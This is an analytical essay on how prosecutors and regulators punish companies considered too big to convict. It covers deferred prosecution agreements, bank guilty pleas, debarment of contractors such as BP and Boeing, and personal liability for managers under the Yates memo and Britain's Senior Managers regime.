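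Markoff accepts part of this. He would keep DPAs for companies whose core business depends on something a conviction would take away, as Andersen's did, and seek to convict the rest. This distinction seems right. A manufacturer that pleads guilty to pollution can still sell its products, and prosecutors who invoke Andersen in such a case are exaggerating H. But the exception covers many of the firms most often called too big to jail.

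In a working paper, *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019) found that companies with deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) or non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) had larger falls in sales and employment afterwards than prosecuted companies. Defenders of the policy would predict the opposite, since they expect DPAs to protect innocent people better than prosecution does. Prosecutors may give DPAs to companies that are already fragile, which could also explain the result. The reforms these agreements require may also be expensive.

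### Banks that pleaded guilty

In 2014 prosecutors finally tested whether they could convict very large banks without causing a panic. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in May to helping Americans evade taxes, and BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, agreed weeks later to plead guilty to violating sanctions, mainly against Sudan. Neither conviction caused a panic. Five more banks agreed in 2015 to plead guilty in the currency-rigging cases.

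| | Who pleaded guilty | Total penalties | Limits on the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse, 2014 | The main bank | $2.6 billion | Kept its US licences |
| BNP Paribas, 2014 | The parent bank | Almost $9 billion | Kept its US licences, but could not clear some dollar payments for a year |
| TD Bank, 2024 | The US bank and its US holding company | More than $3 billion | Kept its charter, but could not grow beyond $434 billion of US assets |
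| Credit Suisse, 2025 | A Swiss service company, by then owned by UBS | $511 million | None on UBS's main business |

Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, but that was nine years after its conviction, and the bank had suffered many other scandals and losses by then.

Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas survived their convictions partly because officials removed the most dangerous consequences. Regulators let both banks keep their US licences. Under Labor Department rules, a convicted firm normally loses for ten years its standard permission to manage pension money, but the department exempted both banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, can also waive the restrictions that follow a conviction. When it did so for the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2014, Commissioner Kara Stein objected that some firms had become "too big to bar".

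The pleas therefore do not prove that the fears about HSBC were baseless. Regulators had told prosecutors in 2012 that they might hold a hearing on the bank's charter, and a conviction followed by a revocation could still have been disastrous. But the later cases show that the government could have avoided much of that danger by coordinating its agencies.

Prosecutors can also soften a conviction by choosing which company in a group pleads guilty. In the LIBOR cases, Japanese subsidiaries of UBS and the Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty in 2013, while their parents received milder deals. In 2014, however, the main banks at Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty themselves. With TD, a Canadian bank, prosecutors convicted the American business but not the parent in Toronto. The American business had committed the crimes, so convicting it alone was less of an evasion than it may seem.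 Three money-laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

The 2025 Credit Suisse plea is the weakest example of a large bank surviving a conviction. The bank kept hiding American clients' money after its 2014 plea, in breach of the agreement, and prosecutors found more than $4 billion in at least 475 accounts. But UBS had taken over Credit Suisse in 2023 and had since absorbed its main legal entity, so prosecutors had little left to convict except a subsidiary. It would have made no sense to destroy UBS over crimes committed at a bank it had bought at the Swiss government's urging.

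The fines were large, but perhaps smaller than the law allowed. According to Garrett, BNP Paribas paid only $140 million as a criminal fine. The rest of what federal prosecutors received was forfeiture, which takes away the proceeds of a crime. The law allows fines of up to twice the gain in addition to forfeiture. Garrett notes that prosecutors disclosed too little about the calculation for anyone to know how large a discount the bank got.

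The convictions were mild in that no bank lost its business, but the cap on TD's growth was a serious penalty. The Comptroller can keep the cap in place until the bank fixes its controls. The bank's owners lose profits every year it lasts, while depositors keep their accounts and borrowers can get new loans elsewhere. An enforcer can maintain such a penalty without hurting many other people, so the threat to impose it on the next bank is believable.

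Alexander and Arlen, in *Does Conviction Matter?*, doubt that a formal conviction matters much to a company's reputation. Customers and suppliers care whether the company is likely to harm them in future, and they can judge that from the facts it admits, which a DPA can publish as fully as a guilty plea. On this view, the main difference is that a guilty plea can lead to exclusions and the loss of licences. If agencies waive those consequences, the plea may deter other banks little more than a DPA would.

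### Reform or favouritism

Supporters of DPAs say they reform a company without ruining people who did nothing wrong. Prosecutors can demand changes that a fine would never produce, and a monitor inside the company can check that those changes are made. *Indicting Corporations Revisited* argues that because a company cannot go to prison or feel shame, tough civil penalties aimed at the guilty part of the business could achieve most of what a conviction does, with less collateral damage.

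Markoff answers that prosecutors can get the same reforms through a guilty plea, and that many of the plea agreements he studied imposed compliance programmes. If so, the promise of reform justifies negotiating with a company but not sparing it a conviction. The case for deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) then depends mainly on the collateral harm a conviction would cause, which is real for some firms but slight for many.

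Critics also argue that the reforms don't last. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) counted 38 corporations, most of them large multinationals, that faced new federal criminal enforcement after signing a deferred prosecution agreement or non-prosecution agreement. UBS signed such agreements in 2009, 2011 and 2012. A subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013, and the bank itself agreed to plead guilty in 2015.

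These figures need some care. Prosecutors made 306 such agreements with companies between 2001 and 2014, so most companies that signed one did not face federal prosecutors again in the period covered. A later case may also concern older crimes. HSBC's 2018 DPA, for example, covered currency trades made in 2010 and 2011, before its first DPA began. Large companies would also dominate any list of repeat offenders because they employ more people. If prosecutors detected one crime a decade for every 10,000 employees, they would catch a company with 200,000 employees twenty times a decade and a company with 1,000 employees once a century, on average.

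It is also unclear whether convictions work better, since Credit Suisse broke its plea agreement too. A stronger criticism is that prosecutors treat large firms leniently even after a second or third offence. An individual with UBS's record could expect a much harsher sentence each time, but UBS paid less for its breach than other banks paid for the offence that put it in breach. Prosecutors who keep offering agreements to the same firm teach it that it can probably get another.

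Support for monitors has also varied by administration. The first Trump administration cut back on them because of the burden on companies, and the Biden administration revived them in 2021, according to *Out of Site, Out of Mind*. A company that commits a crime under one administration may negotiate its reforms with another.

### The Justice Department's policy in 2026

On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department announced a single policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. The department will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and repairs the damage, "absent certain limited aggravating circumstances", according to its *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*. Such a company pays no criminal penalty and gets no monitor, according to Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy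 for all criminal cases* (2026). The aggravating circumstances include especially serious or widespread misconduct.

A company that cooperates but narrowly misses these conditions can still get an NPA lasting less than three years, with no monitor and a penalty cut by 50 to 75 percent, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* (2026). In one stricter change, prosecutors now take a broader view of a company's past offences, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

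Prosecutors soften charges against firms to learn of crimes sooner and to charge the people responsible. In July 2026 the Justice Department declined to prosecute Campus Eye Management, which had reported alleged healthcare fraud and kickbacks and agreed to compensate victims, and separately charged an executive, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Sets Priorities for New National Fraud Enforcement Division* (2026).

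The offer of leniency is probably more attractive to a small company than to a giant one. A small company that stays silent risks ruin if prosecutors discover its misconduct, so it has much to gain from a promise of no charges. A firm that expects an affordable settlement in any case gains less by confessing, and in Werle's model such firms may have little reason to cooperate in good faith. The terms have also become more lenient. A large bank with widespread misconduct that came forward and cooperated could now avoid both the filed charges and the monitor that HSBC had to accept in 2012.

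In August 2026 a new National Fraud Enforcement Division took over several of the Justice Department's fraud functions and named corporate misconduct as one of its five priorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *DOJ's National Fraud Enforcement Division Announces Sweeping Enforcement Priorities* (2026). Law360 reported that, under a department memo, prosecutors are to give great weight to whether a corporate fraud involves government programmes, national security or immigration offences. The division must also follow the department's general policies on companies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*, so its prosecutors presumably still weigh collateral harm.

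The department has become more willing to indict some companies. In 2025 its Fraud Section indicted three, its first in 15 years, according to the lawyer Sean Tonolli. They were the voting-technology company Smartmatic, the online mental health company Done Global, and Mindful Mental Wellness, charged in connection with Done. None of the three was large enough for its failure to threaten the wider economy.

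## Suppliers the government cannot do without

A company can be too important to punish because its customers have nobody else to buy from, even if its failure would bring down no other firm. According to Werle, KPMG's lawyers made this argument against an indictment in 2005, when only four large auditors were left. Unlike many of a failing bank's trading partners, KPMG's clients had not lent it money, but the listed companies among them needed an auditor by law. US rules also stop an auditor from selling many kinds of consulting to a company it audits. A large client leaving KPMG might already have hired one of the other three firms to run its computer systems and another to do its internal audits, leaving only one large firm to choose from.

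In August 2005 KPMG signed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). It admitted to fraud, agreed to pay $456 million and closed the practice that gave tax advice to wealthy individuals. It continued to audit its clients, including the Justice Department.

When an enforcer is also a customer, it bears part of the collateral harm, H. A government that excludes its only aircraft supplier may have to go without aircraft, whereas the harm from ruining a bank falls mostly on people other than the prosecutor. The officials who would have to find a replacement supplier know a lot about that harm, but they also have a reason to exaggerate it.

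### Debarment and the ways around it

A government's most powerful threat against a supplier is usually debarment, which excludes the supplier from future contracts. In the United States, debarment generally lasts up to three years and applies across the federal government, as Stevenson and Wagoner explain in *FCPA Sanctions* (2011), an article on companies that bribe foreign officials. A few laws, such as the Clean Water Act, require exclusion for certain offences. For bribery, false statements and most other misconduct, an agency official decides whether to debar the company. The official can do so without a conviction, even if the company has signed a DPA or a non-prosecution agreement (NPA).

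The official has to decide whether the company is "presently responsible", meaning fit to do business with now. The legal purpose of debarment is to protect the government from bad suppliers, not to punish them for the past, so a company can escape it by investigating itself, disciplining the culprits and improving its controls, much the same steps prosecutors demand in a settlement. Siemens pleaded guilty in 2008 to breaking US anti-corruption law, and the Pentagon's purchasing agency formally declared it a responsible contractor the same year, according to Fortune's *Boeing’s guilty plea to criminal charge* (2024).

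Prosecutors can also choose a charge that makes debarment less likely. BAE Systems, a British arms maker, paid about $400 million in 2010 over corrupt payments abroad. Prosecutors charged it with making false statements rather than bribery, which Stevenson and Wagoner think protected it from debarment. False statements can also lead to debarment, so the protection may have been less complete than they suggest. Within a year BAE had won more than $6 billion in new federal contracts. If it made a 10 percent profit on them, the fine equaled about two-thirds of that profit.

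If an agency does debar a company, any other agency can still buy from it by stating "the compelling reasons" in writing.

Debarment is common for small firms and very rare for large ones. The Defense Department suspended or debarred contractors 898 times in 1987. But between 1990 and 2002, the government suspended only one of its 43 largest contractors, for five days, although many of them had repeatedly broken the law. Other countries seem no stricter. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the "Too Big to Debar" Problem a Problem?*, the OECD found that only 2 of 427 foreign bribery cases had led to debarment. Large firms can also afford better lawyers and compliance departments, so governments' dependence on them may not explain the whole gap.

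In 2010 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to make debarment mandatory for foreign bribery, but the Senate never acted on it. Sheppard Mullin's *Mandatory Debarment for FCPA Violations?* objects that such a rule would turn a forward-looking safeguard into an extra punishment. A more practical problem is that the rule would only move the decision to the prosecutor who chooses the charge. The Justice Department told Congress that mandatory debarment would probably end a contractor's revenues. A prosecutor who believes this will look for a different charge when the government needs the contractor, as happened with BAE.

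### BP's suspension

Even a very large supplier can lose its eligibility for new federal contracts, as BP did. In November 2012 BP agreed to pay $4.5 billion to settle criminal charges over the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Environmental Protection Agency then suspended it, and the suspension lasted until March 2014. BP was the Pentagon's top fuel supplier and had received $1.47 billion in federal money in 2011, according to Public Citizen.

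The threat was believable because other companies sell the same fuel. If they had charged 2 percent more, replacing all of BP's federal business would have cost the government about $30 million more a year. The suspension also left existing contracts in place, so the government did not have to replace BP's fuel immediately.

It may have helped that the EPA was not the main customer. *Too Big to Obey*, by the law professor Rena Steinzor and Anne Havemann, had argued for debarment. Steinzor complained that the Pentagon had the same power and had not bothered to look for another supplier. The EPA had been slow too. ProPublica reported that the EPA lawyer Jeanne Pascal had spent 12 years considering whether BP's record should disqualify the company.

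The penalty was credible partly because it was mild. BP's chief executive, Bob Dudley, said it was "not distracting us from what we do", according to the Center for Progressive Reform. BP already held more than 700 blocks in the Gulf and could manage for a while without new ones. But it fought the suspension with a 127-page legal filing, so the penalty presumably mattered more to the company than Dudley admitted.

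### Three deals with Boeing

Boeing is much harder to replace. Legal Dive reported that it is one of the five largest US military contractors, helps run the International Space Station and has only one rival in large passenger jets. Government contracts brought in 37 percent of its revenue in 2023, according to XM's *How Boeing's plea deal could affect the planemaker*.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots were unfamiliar with changes to the flight-control software, and Boeing later admitted that two employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about those changes. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) with it the same day. Boeing agreed to pay a penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500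 million to the victims' families, according to DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021). The penalty was only about a tenth of the total.

In January 2024, two days before Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement expired, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. In May the government declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an effective anti-fraud programme, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing disagreed, but in July it agreed to plead guilty.

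| | DPA, 2021 | Proposed plea, 2024 | NPA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| New criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Money for families | $500 million | Left to the judge | $444.5 million |
| Outside oversight | No monitor | Monitor chosen by the government | Consultant chosen by Boeing |

According to the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), the plea would also have put Boeing on probation for three years and required it to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

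Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected Boeing's plea agreement in December 2024 (*Order*, 2024). He objected to a clause under which the government would choose the monitor in keeping with its "commitment to diversity and inclusion", because he thought it would bring race into the choice. He also objected that the court would have no part in choosing the monitor and could not enforce the monitor's recommendations. He wanted closer supervision of Boeing, but his ruling made possible a later deal with less supervision.

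In May 2025, weeks before the trial was due to start, prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. The company promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including the same $455 million for compliance and safety.

O'Connor granted the request in November 2025 although he plainly disliked it. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, he wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. But under binding precedent, a judge can refuse a dismissal only if prosecutors act in bad faith, for instance because they have taken a bribe, or give no real reasons. A judge cannot refuse merely because he disagrees with their view of the public interest.

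Some of the families appealed and lost in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the challenge to the 2021 deal was moot because Boeing's breach had already ended the deal, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. The court declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

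### Dependence or a difficult trial

Many observers thought the government spared Boeing because it needed the company. Mark Lindquist, a lawyer for victims' families, told The Spokesman-Review in 2024 that prosecutors had to hold Boeing somewhat accountable without damaging its place in the economy and national security. When the government moved to drop the case, Fortune (2025) reported that experts believed a conviction could have jeopardised Boeing's status as a federal contractor.

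Prosecutors gave other reasons in the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025). They cited the risk of losing at trial, Boeing's progress on compliance and the many FAA inspectors now working in its factories. They also reported that the families of more than 110 victims supported the deal, did not oppose it or preferred to settle. They did not mention the government's need for Boeing's products, but they may have considered it, since they wrote that they had followed the department's principles for charging companies, which include collateral harm.

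The risk of losing is the weakest of these reasons. Prosecutors pointed out that a jury had acquitted a Boeing pilot of charges over the same conduct, and that Boeing would dispute having broken the DPA. O'Connor called this risk "unserious". Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the crime, and the DPA gave the government sole power to decide whether Boeing had broken it. The pilot had mainly argued that he was a scapegoat for the company's culture, a defence that would have been little help to Boeing.

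Prosecutors were more convincing about what a trial could add. They argued in the Justice Department's *Government’s Consolidated Reply in Support of Its Rule 48(a) Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the largest gain they could prove was the $243.6 million Boeing had saved by initially avoiding extra pilot training. The law caps the fine at twice the gain, or $487.2 million, and Boeing's two penalties already added up to that. The families might also have received nothing from a conviction, because a judge can decline to order compensation if calculating it would require hundreds of small trials. By signing the non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors gave up the conviction, probation and a monitor, but probably little money.

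The government's dependence on Boeing cannot by itself explain why prosecutors gave up a conviction, which matters to such a company largely because of its government contracts. They had been willing to convict Boeing in July 2024, when the government needed the company just as much. Between that plea deal and the one that dropped the conviction, the judge rejected the plea, a new administration took office, and the Justice Department issued new guidance on when to require monitors. Dependence may have influenced the 2021 deal, but the evidence for that is mostly the opinion of outsiders. At the time, the department said it did not require a monitor because the misconduct was limited to particular individuals, according to PubKGroup.

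There is stronger evidence that the government's dependence on Boeing would have affected what followed a conviction. Fortune reported that in July 2024 Boeing was already talking to the Pentagon about how to keep its contracts after a guilty plea. A lawyer quoted by Legal Dive expected the government to grant waivers on national security grounds, and approved of its doing so. Boeing's shares rose by about 0.5 percent on the day of the news, though investors may have been expecting a plea. The probable waivers made it easier for prosecutors to seek a conviction, because they reduced H, but they also made the conviction less frightening to other large suppliers.

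### Making exclusion believable

The Global Anticorruption Blog discusses proposals for partial or incremental debarment, in which officials exclude a company from some of its government business and could extend the exclusion if it fails to reform. Suppose a government buys $10 billion of equipment a year from one company, and only that company can make $7 billion of it. Nobody will believe a threat to stop buying all of it, but the government could exclude the company from the other $3 billion. If the company earns a 10 percent profit on its sales, it would lose $300 million a year, or $900 million over three years, which is almost twice what Boeing paid in criminal penalties.

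Officials could do this under the current rules by debarring the company and granting waivers only for products they cannot get elsewhere. But a partial ban reduces competition. If only two companies bid for that $3 billion of work and one is banned, the other can raise its prices. A 5 percent increase would cost the government $150 million a year. The threat of a ban is therefore more believable when there are several bidders.

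Regulators can also restrict one product while the company keeps supplying everything else. After the Alaska Airlines incident, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month and did not let Boeing raise the rate to 42 until October 2025. Airlines waited longer for aircraft, but the Pentagon's orders were unaffected. The limit worked much like the cap on TD Bank's growth.

Stevenson and Wagoner recommend that the government spread its contracts among more suppliers. Keeping a second supplier is expensive, because the government may have to pay for two designs and two factories, and the second company must be able to take over the work fairly quickly. But a second supplier reduces H before anyone commits an offence, and competition may recover part of the cost.

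The US Air Force once had such an alternative to Boeing. In July 2003 it suspended three of the company's units that worked on rocket launches, because employees had obtained confidential documents from a rival, Lockheed Martin. It also moved seven launches to Lockheed, which had a comparable rocket. The suspension lasted about 20 months, while the rest of Boeing kept selling to the government. In 2006 the two companies merged their launch businesses, which left the Air Force with only one launch supplier for its larger satellites until 2015, when SpaceX qualified to launch some of them.

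## Punishing managers when the company cannot be punished

Even when a government cannot risk ruining a bank or losing an aircraft maker, it can usually fine, ban or imprison the company's managers. The managers' families suffer, but depositors keep their money and the factories keep working, so the collateral harm, H, is small. Personal penalties could therefore replace some of the deterrence lost when a company is too important to punish.

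### Adding the manager to the calculation

Werle illustrates a formal model with a hypothetical bank that expects to clear $300 million from a crime because its fine cannot exceed $2 billion. In the model, the government announces its penalties, the bank sets a manager's pay, and the manager decides how much illegal business to do. Prosecutors detect and punish a crime with probability σ. They can fine the bank F, fine the manager M, and imprison her, which she dreads as much as losing J dollars. M cannot exceed what she owns. Werle adds a ceiling on F, called ξ, which is the largest fine officials would dare to impose.

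If the crime brings in G, it stops paying when

σ × (F + M + J) ≥ G

Here G is $500 million and σ is 10 percent, so the penalties must add up to $5 billion. F cannot exceed $2 billion. If the manager can pay $50 million, the expected fines are $205 million, and the crime still yields an expected profit of $295 million. Only J can rise further. The full model replaces G with the harm the crime does to society, so penalties must be even heavier when a crime does more damage than it earns.

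The formula adds the manager's penalties to the bank's because a bank that wants the crime must pay her enough to take the risk. Taken literally, this means prison would deter the crime only if she dreaded it as much as losing $2.95 billion, since the bank could compensate her for anything less out of its profits. Few real banks could make such a deal. The offer would be evidence of a conspiracy, and the directors who approved it would risk prison too. A manager is more likely to weigh prison against an ordinary bonus. If the crime would raise her bonus by $5 million, a one-in-ten chance of prison is enough to stop her, provided she dreads prison more than losing $50 million.

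Deterring managers may not require long prison sentences. Werle relies on the law professor John Coffee's argument that white-collar offenders suffer much of the harm of prison at the start, when they lose their freedom and reputation. If so, making conviction more likely deters managers better than adding years to the sentence.

### Why a protected firm keeps quiet

Prosecutors usually need the company's help to convict its managers, and they offer a lower fine in return. The $2 billion ceiling undermines this offer. If prosecutors promise to halve the $5 billion fine in return for a confession, the reduced fine of $2.5 billion is still above the ceiling, so the bank would still pay $2 billion. Confessing would only turn a one-in-ten chance of paying into a certainty.

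Staying silent costs this bank $200 million on average, so prosecutors would have to offer a fine below that to make confessing worthwhile. Under the Justice Department's 2026 policy, many companies that confess face no criminal penalty. But they must still repair the damage, which could easily cost this bank more than $200 million.

Once the fine for concealed crimes has reached the ceiling, heavier personal penalties for managers give a bank a reason to spend less on finding their crimes. A bank that investigates itself exposes its managers to a greater risk of prison, and in the model it must pay them more to accept that risk. The threat of prison still deters managers, but prosecutors cannot count on the bank for the evidence they need to carry it out. Werle concludes that prosecutors should investigate for themselves and require outside monitors.

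Werle cites Standard Chartered, which signed a deferred prosecution agreement over sanctions violations in 2012. Prosecutors reopened the case in 2014 to find out whether the bank's internal investigation had concealed part of the wrongdoing. The bank accepted a three-year extension of the agreement but paid nothing more at the time. In April 2019, however, it agreed to pay American and British authorities about $1.1 billion over sanctions violations and weak controls, so incomplete disclosure may eventually have cost the bank more than his example suggests.

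### How often prosecutors charge individuals

In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), Garrett found that American prosecutors charged individuals in only 104 of the 306 cases (34 percent) they settled with companies through deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements between 2001 and 2014. They charged 414 people in those cases.

| Outcome for the 414 people charged | Number |
|---|---|
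| Pleaded guilty | 266 |
| Convicted at trial | 42 |
| Charges dismissed before trial | 52 |
| Acquitted at trial | 11 |
| Not convicted, with the case pending or the defendant abroad | 40 |

Only 128 of the 308 people convicted went to jail, for an average of 40 months. The 144 who were fined paid an average of $382,000. Most of the people charged were middle managers, but 26 were chief executives and 28 were chief financial officers.

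These figures suggest that the threat of jail was weak. Suppose again that prosecutors detect one crime in ten. They then charge somebody in 34 percent of cases, and about 31 percent of those charged go to jail. Multiplying the three rates gives a guilty manager about a 1 percent chance of jail, or less if prosecutors might overlook her. At those odds, a $5 million bonus is worth the risk unless she dreads jail as much as losing $500 million. The 306 companies were of all sizes, so the odds at the very largest could differ.

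Prosecutors did better after hundreds of American savings and loan associations failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, charging more than 1,100 people and convicting 839. Many of those lenders were small and had already collapsed. In some, the person in control had used the lender to commit the fraud, so it was easier to show who was responsible than it would be at a global bank, where a dozen departments may have handled the same transaction.

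### Why the evidence stops below the top

In *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing*, a memo she wrote as deputy attorney general, Yates (2015) described why it is hard to prosecute individual managers. Large companies spread decisions over many levels, and senior executives may be far from the daily work in which the crime takes place. To prove what an executive knew and intended, investigators may have to reconstruct events from millions of documents, some of which are hard to obtain because of foreign laws or other restrictions.

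Prosecutors need less evidence against the company than against an individual executive. They must show that some employee committed the crime, but it may not matter which of several executives approved it. They can therefore be ready to settle with the company long before they could convict any one person. A settlement brings a large fine and favourable headlines, and no appeal court can reverse it. The executives who negotiate for the company also want the investigation to end. Werle calls this tacit collusion, meaning that both sides do what suits them without having to agree on it.

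Much of the evidence also comes from lawyers and accountants whom the company pays. They can satisfy the client without lying, by not looking very hard. Occasionally they do worse. In 2014 New York's Department of Financial Services fined the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers $25 million for altering a report on sanctions violations at the request of Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi, the bank under investigation.

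Justice Department officials have said they would have charged more people if they had had the evidence. Some business groups argue that there were often no crimes to prove and that companies settle to avoid the expense and uncertainty of an investigation. Both explanations probably fit some cases. But the strength of the evidence depends partly on how hard prosecutors look for it, so a lack of evidence after a short investigation is only a weak sign that executives were innocent.

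### What the Yates memo changed

Yates told prosecutors to give a company no credit for cooperating unless it disclosed all relevant facts about every individual involved, however senior. Companies could no longer earn partial credit by describing the scheme without saying who ran it. Prosecutors were to focus on individuals from the start, and could not promise them immunity as part of a company's settlement except in extraordinary circumstances or under an approved policy such as antitrust leniency. Before settling with a company, prosecutors needed a plan for finishing the individual cases, and they had to record why if they decided to charge no individuals.

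About a week later, prosecutors announced a DPA with General Motors over defective ignition switches. The company forfeited $900 million. The agreed statement of facts described what particular employees had known about the defect, but prosecutors charged none of them. The investigation began long before the memo, so the case was not a fair test of it, but it showed how much discretion prosecutors still had. Judges have little power to make them charge individuals. A trial judge rejected a DPA with the aerospace company Fokker Services partly because prosecutors had charged no individuals, but the 2016 appeal in that case limited judges' control over DPAs.

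The Justice Department narrowed Yates's condition in 2018 to people substantially involved in the misconduct, and widened it again in 2021. The 2026 policy keeps the condition for companies that want full credit, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Department of Justice Introduces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, said the policy rewards companies that come forward "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers", according to the Justice Department.

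Yates's condition, that a company must name the individuals responsible to get a reduced penalty, is useful against an ordinary company, which may badly need the reduction. A company that is too big to punish severely has much less to lose by withholding names, so the condition is probably weakest at the firms where personal penalties matter most.

### Deciding in advance who is responsible

Britain tries to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and expanded in December 2019 to about 48,000 other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run it.

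Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a responsibilities map shows how the firm divides its work among them. The regulators approve people before they take these jobs. The firm must certify every year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their roles.

Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the rules. If they delegate a task, they must choose a suitable person and supervise the work, according to Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation*. They must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know.

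Suppose a bank has moved drug money for three years. In an ordinary criminal case, prosecutors have to find out who knew. Under the British regime, investigators can look up who was responsible for money-laundering controls and ask what that person did about the warnings. An executive who never read the warnings may have a defence to a criminal charge, but failing to read them could itself breach the duty to take reasonable steps. Regulators still have to prove that the executive's steps were inadequate. Parliament had planned to put the burden of proof on managers, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

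The regime makes personal penalties more likely, but they are usually fines and bans from the industry, which are milder than prison. A regulator can impose them while the bank stays open, and a ban can matter a great deal to someone in mid-career.

Australia and Ireland have adopted similar systems. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. It requires firms to hold back part of senior executives' bonuses. Ireland's rules for senior executives took effect in July 2024. The law behind them also lets the central bank act against a manager without first proving a case against the firm, which could matter a great deal when officials are afraid to accuse the firm.

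### Ten years of the British regime

The regime has produced few penalties. By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020). The FCA fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but he kept his job.

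The PRA later fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, partly for failing to take reasonable steps to control the business. It was only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the regime's conduct rules, according to JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined*.

The current caseload looks bigger. Ward (2026) reports in *Is the UK’s FCA becoming a financial crime regulator* that the FCA had 127 open operations involving 218 individuals and 108 firms at the end of March 2026. But 56 of the operations concerned fraud, so many of those individuals may be suspected fraudsters rather than senior managers at regulated firms. Ward, a lawyer who advises such firms, says fewer than 1 percent of new cases are solely against individuals, while Latham & Watkins reports that six of 23 FCA cases concern only individuals. The two counts presumably cover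 different sets of cases, but neither suggests regulators often use the regime against the heads of large banks.

Regulators say the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines, according to Latham & Watkins. The low number of fines cannot settle whether they are right, because there could be few fines either if managers believe the threat and behave well, or if officials rarely investigate and nobody believes it. It would be better to compare misconduct at firms before and after they joined the regime, and the staggered start in 2016 and 2019 offers one way to do that.

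### The British reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the British government proposed to simplify the regime. It received 58 responses, many from the industry, and most supported the plan. Firms complained that annual certification required thousands of repeated checks and that the certificate had become a formality. Ministers concluded in their reply, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), that several of the legal requirements did not improve governance or conduct. They and the regulators aim to halve the burden on firms.

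The first changes, which took effect in April 2026, cut the number of certification roles by about 15 percent and raised many of the thresholds above which a firm faces stricter rules by 30 percent, according to the FCA (2026). In October the regulators proposed to go much further and end certification for about 139,000 people. The proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Far fewer jobs would need enhanced checks by regulators, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026). For some senior posts, a firm would only have to notify the regulators of its choice. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could get through.

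Much of this leaves the central threat intact. Certification covers people below the top, and managers a firm appoints by notification would have the same duties as those the regulators approve. But the government wants to move the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from legislation into the regulators' rulebooks, where regulators could improve them quickly but could also more easily weaken them under industry pressure. The changes to legislation depend on a bill that had not become law by late November 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026).

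### Taking back pay

A bank can also deter its managers by holding back part of their bonuses, or by reclaiming bonuses it has already paid, which is known as clawback. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers did neither after their profits turned into losses. Holding money back is more reliable, because the firm does not have to sue a former executive who may have spent it.

In Australia, firms must generally hold back at least 40 percent of a senior executive's variable pay for four years. An executive who earns a $5 million bonus in each of four years could lose $8 million in withheld pay if the business collapsed at the end of the fourth year. The other $12 million would already have been paid, and the firm could recover it only if its contracts or the law allowed clawback.

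Taking back bonuses works better against reckless bets than against hidden crimes. A bet that ruins the bank becomes public, so the executive can expect to lose the money. If a crime has only a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, taking back a $5 million bonus costs the executive $500,000 on average and leaves an expected gain of $4.5 million. To deter hidden crimes, the authorities must also impose a penalty that exceeds the gain, such as a ban or prison.

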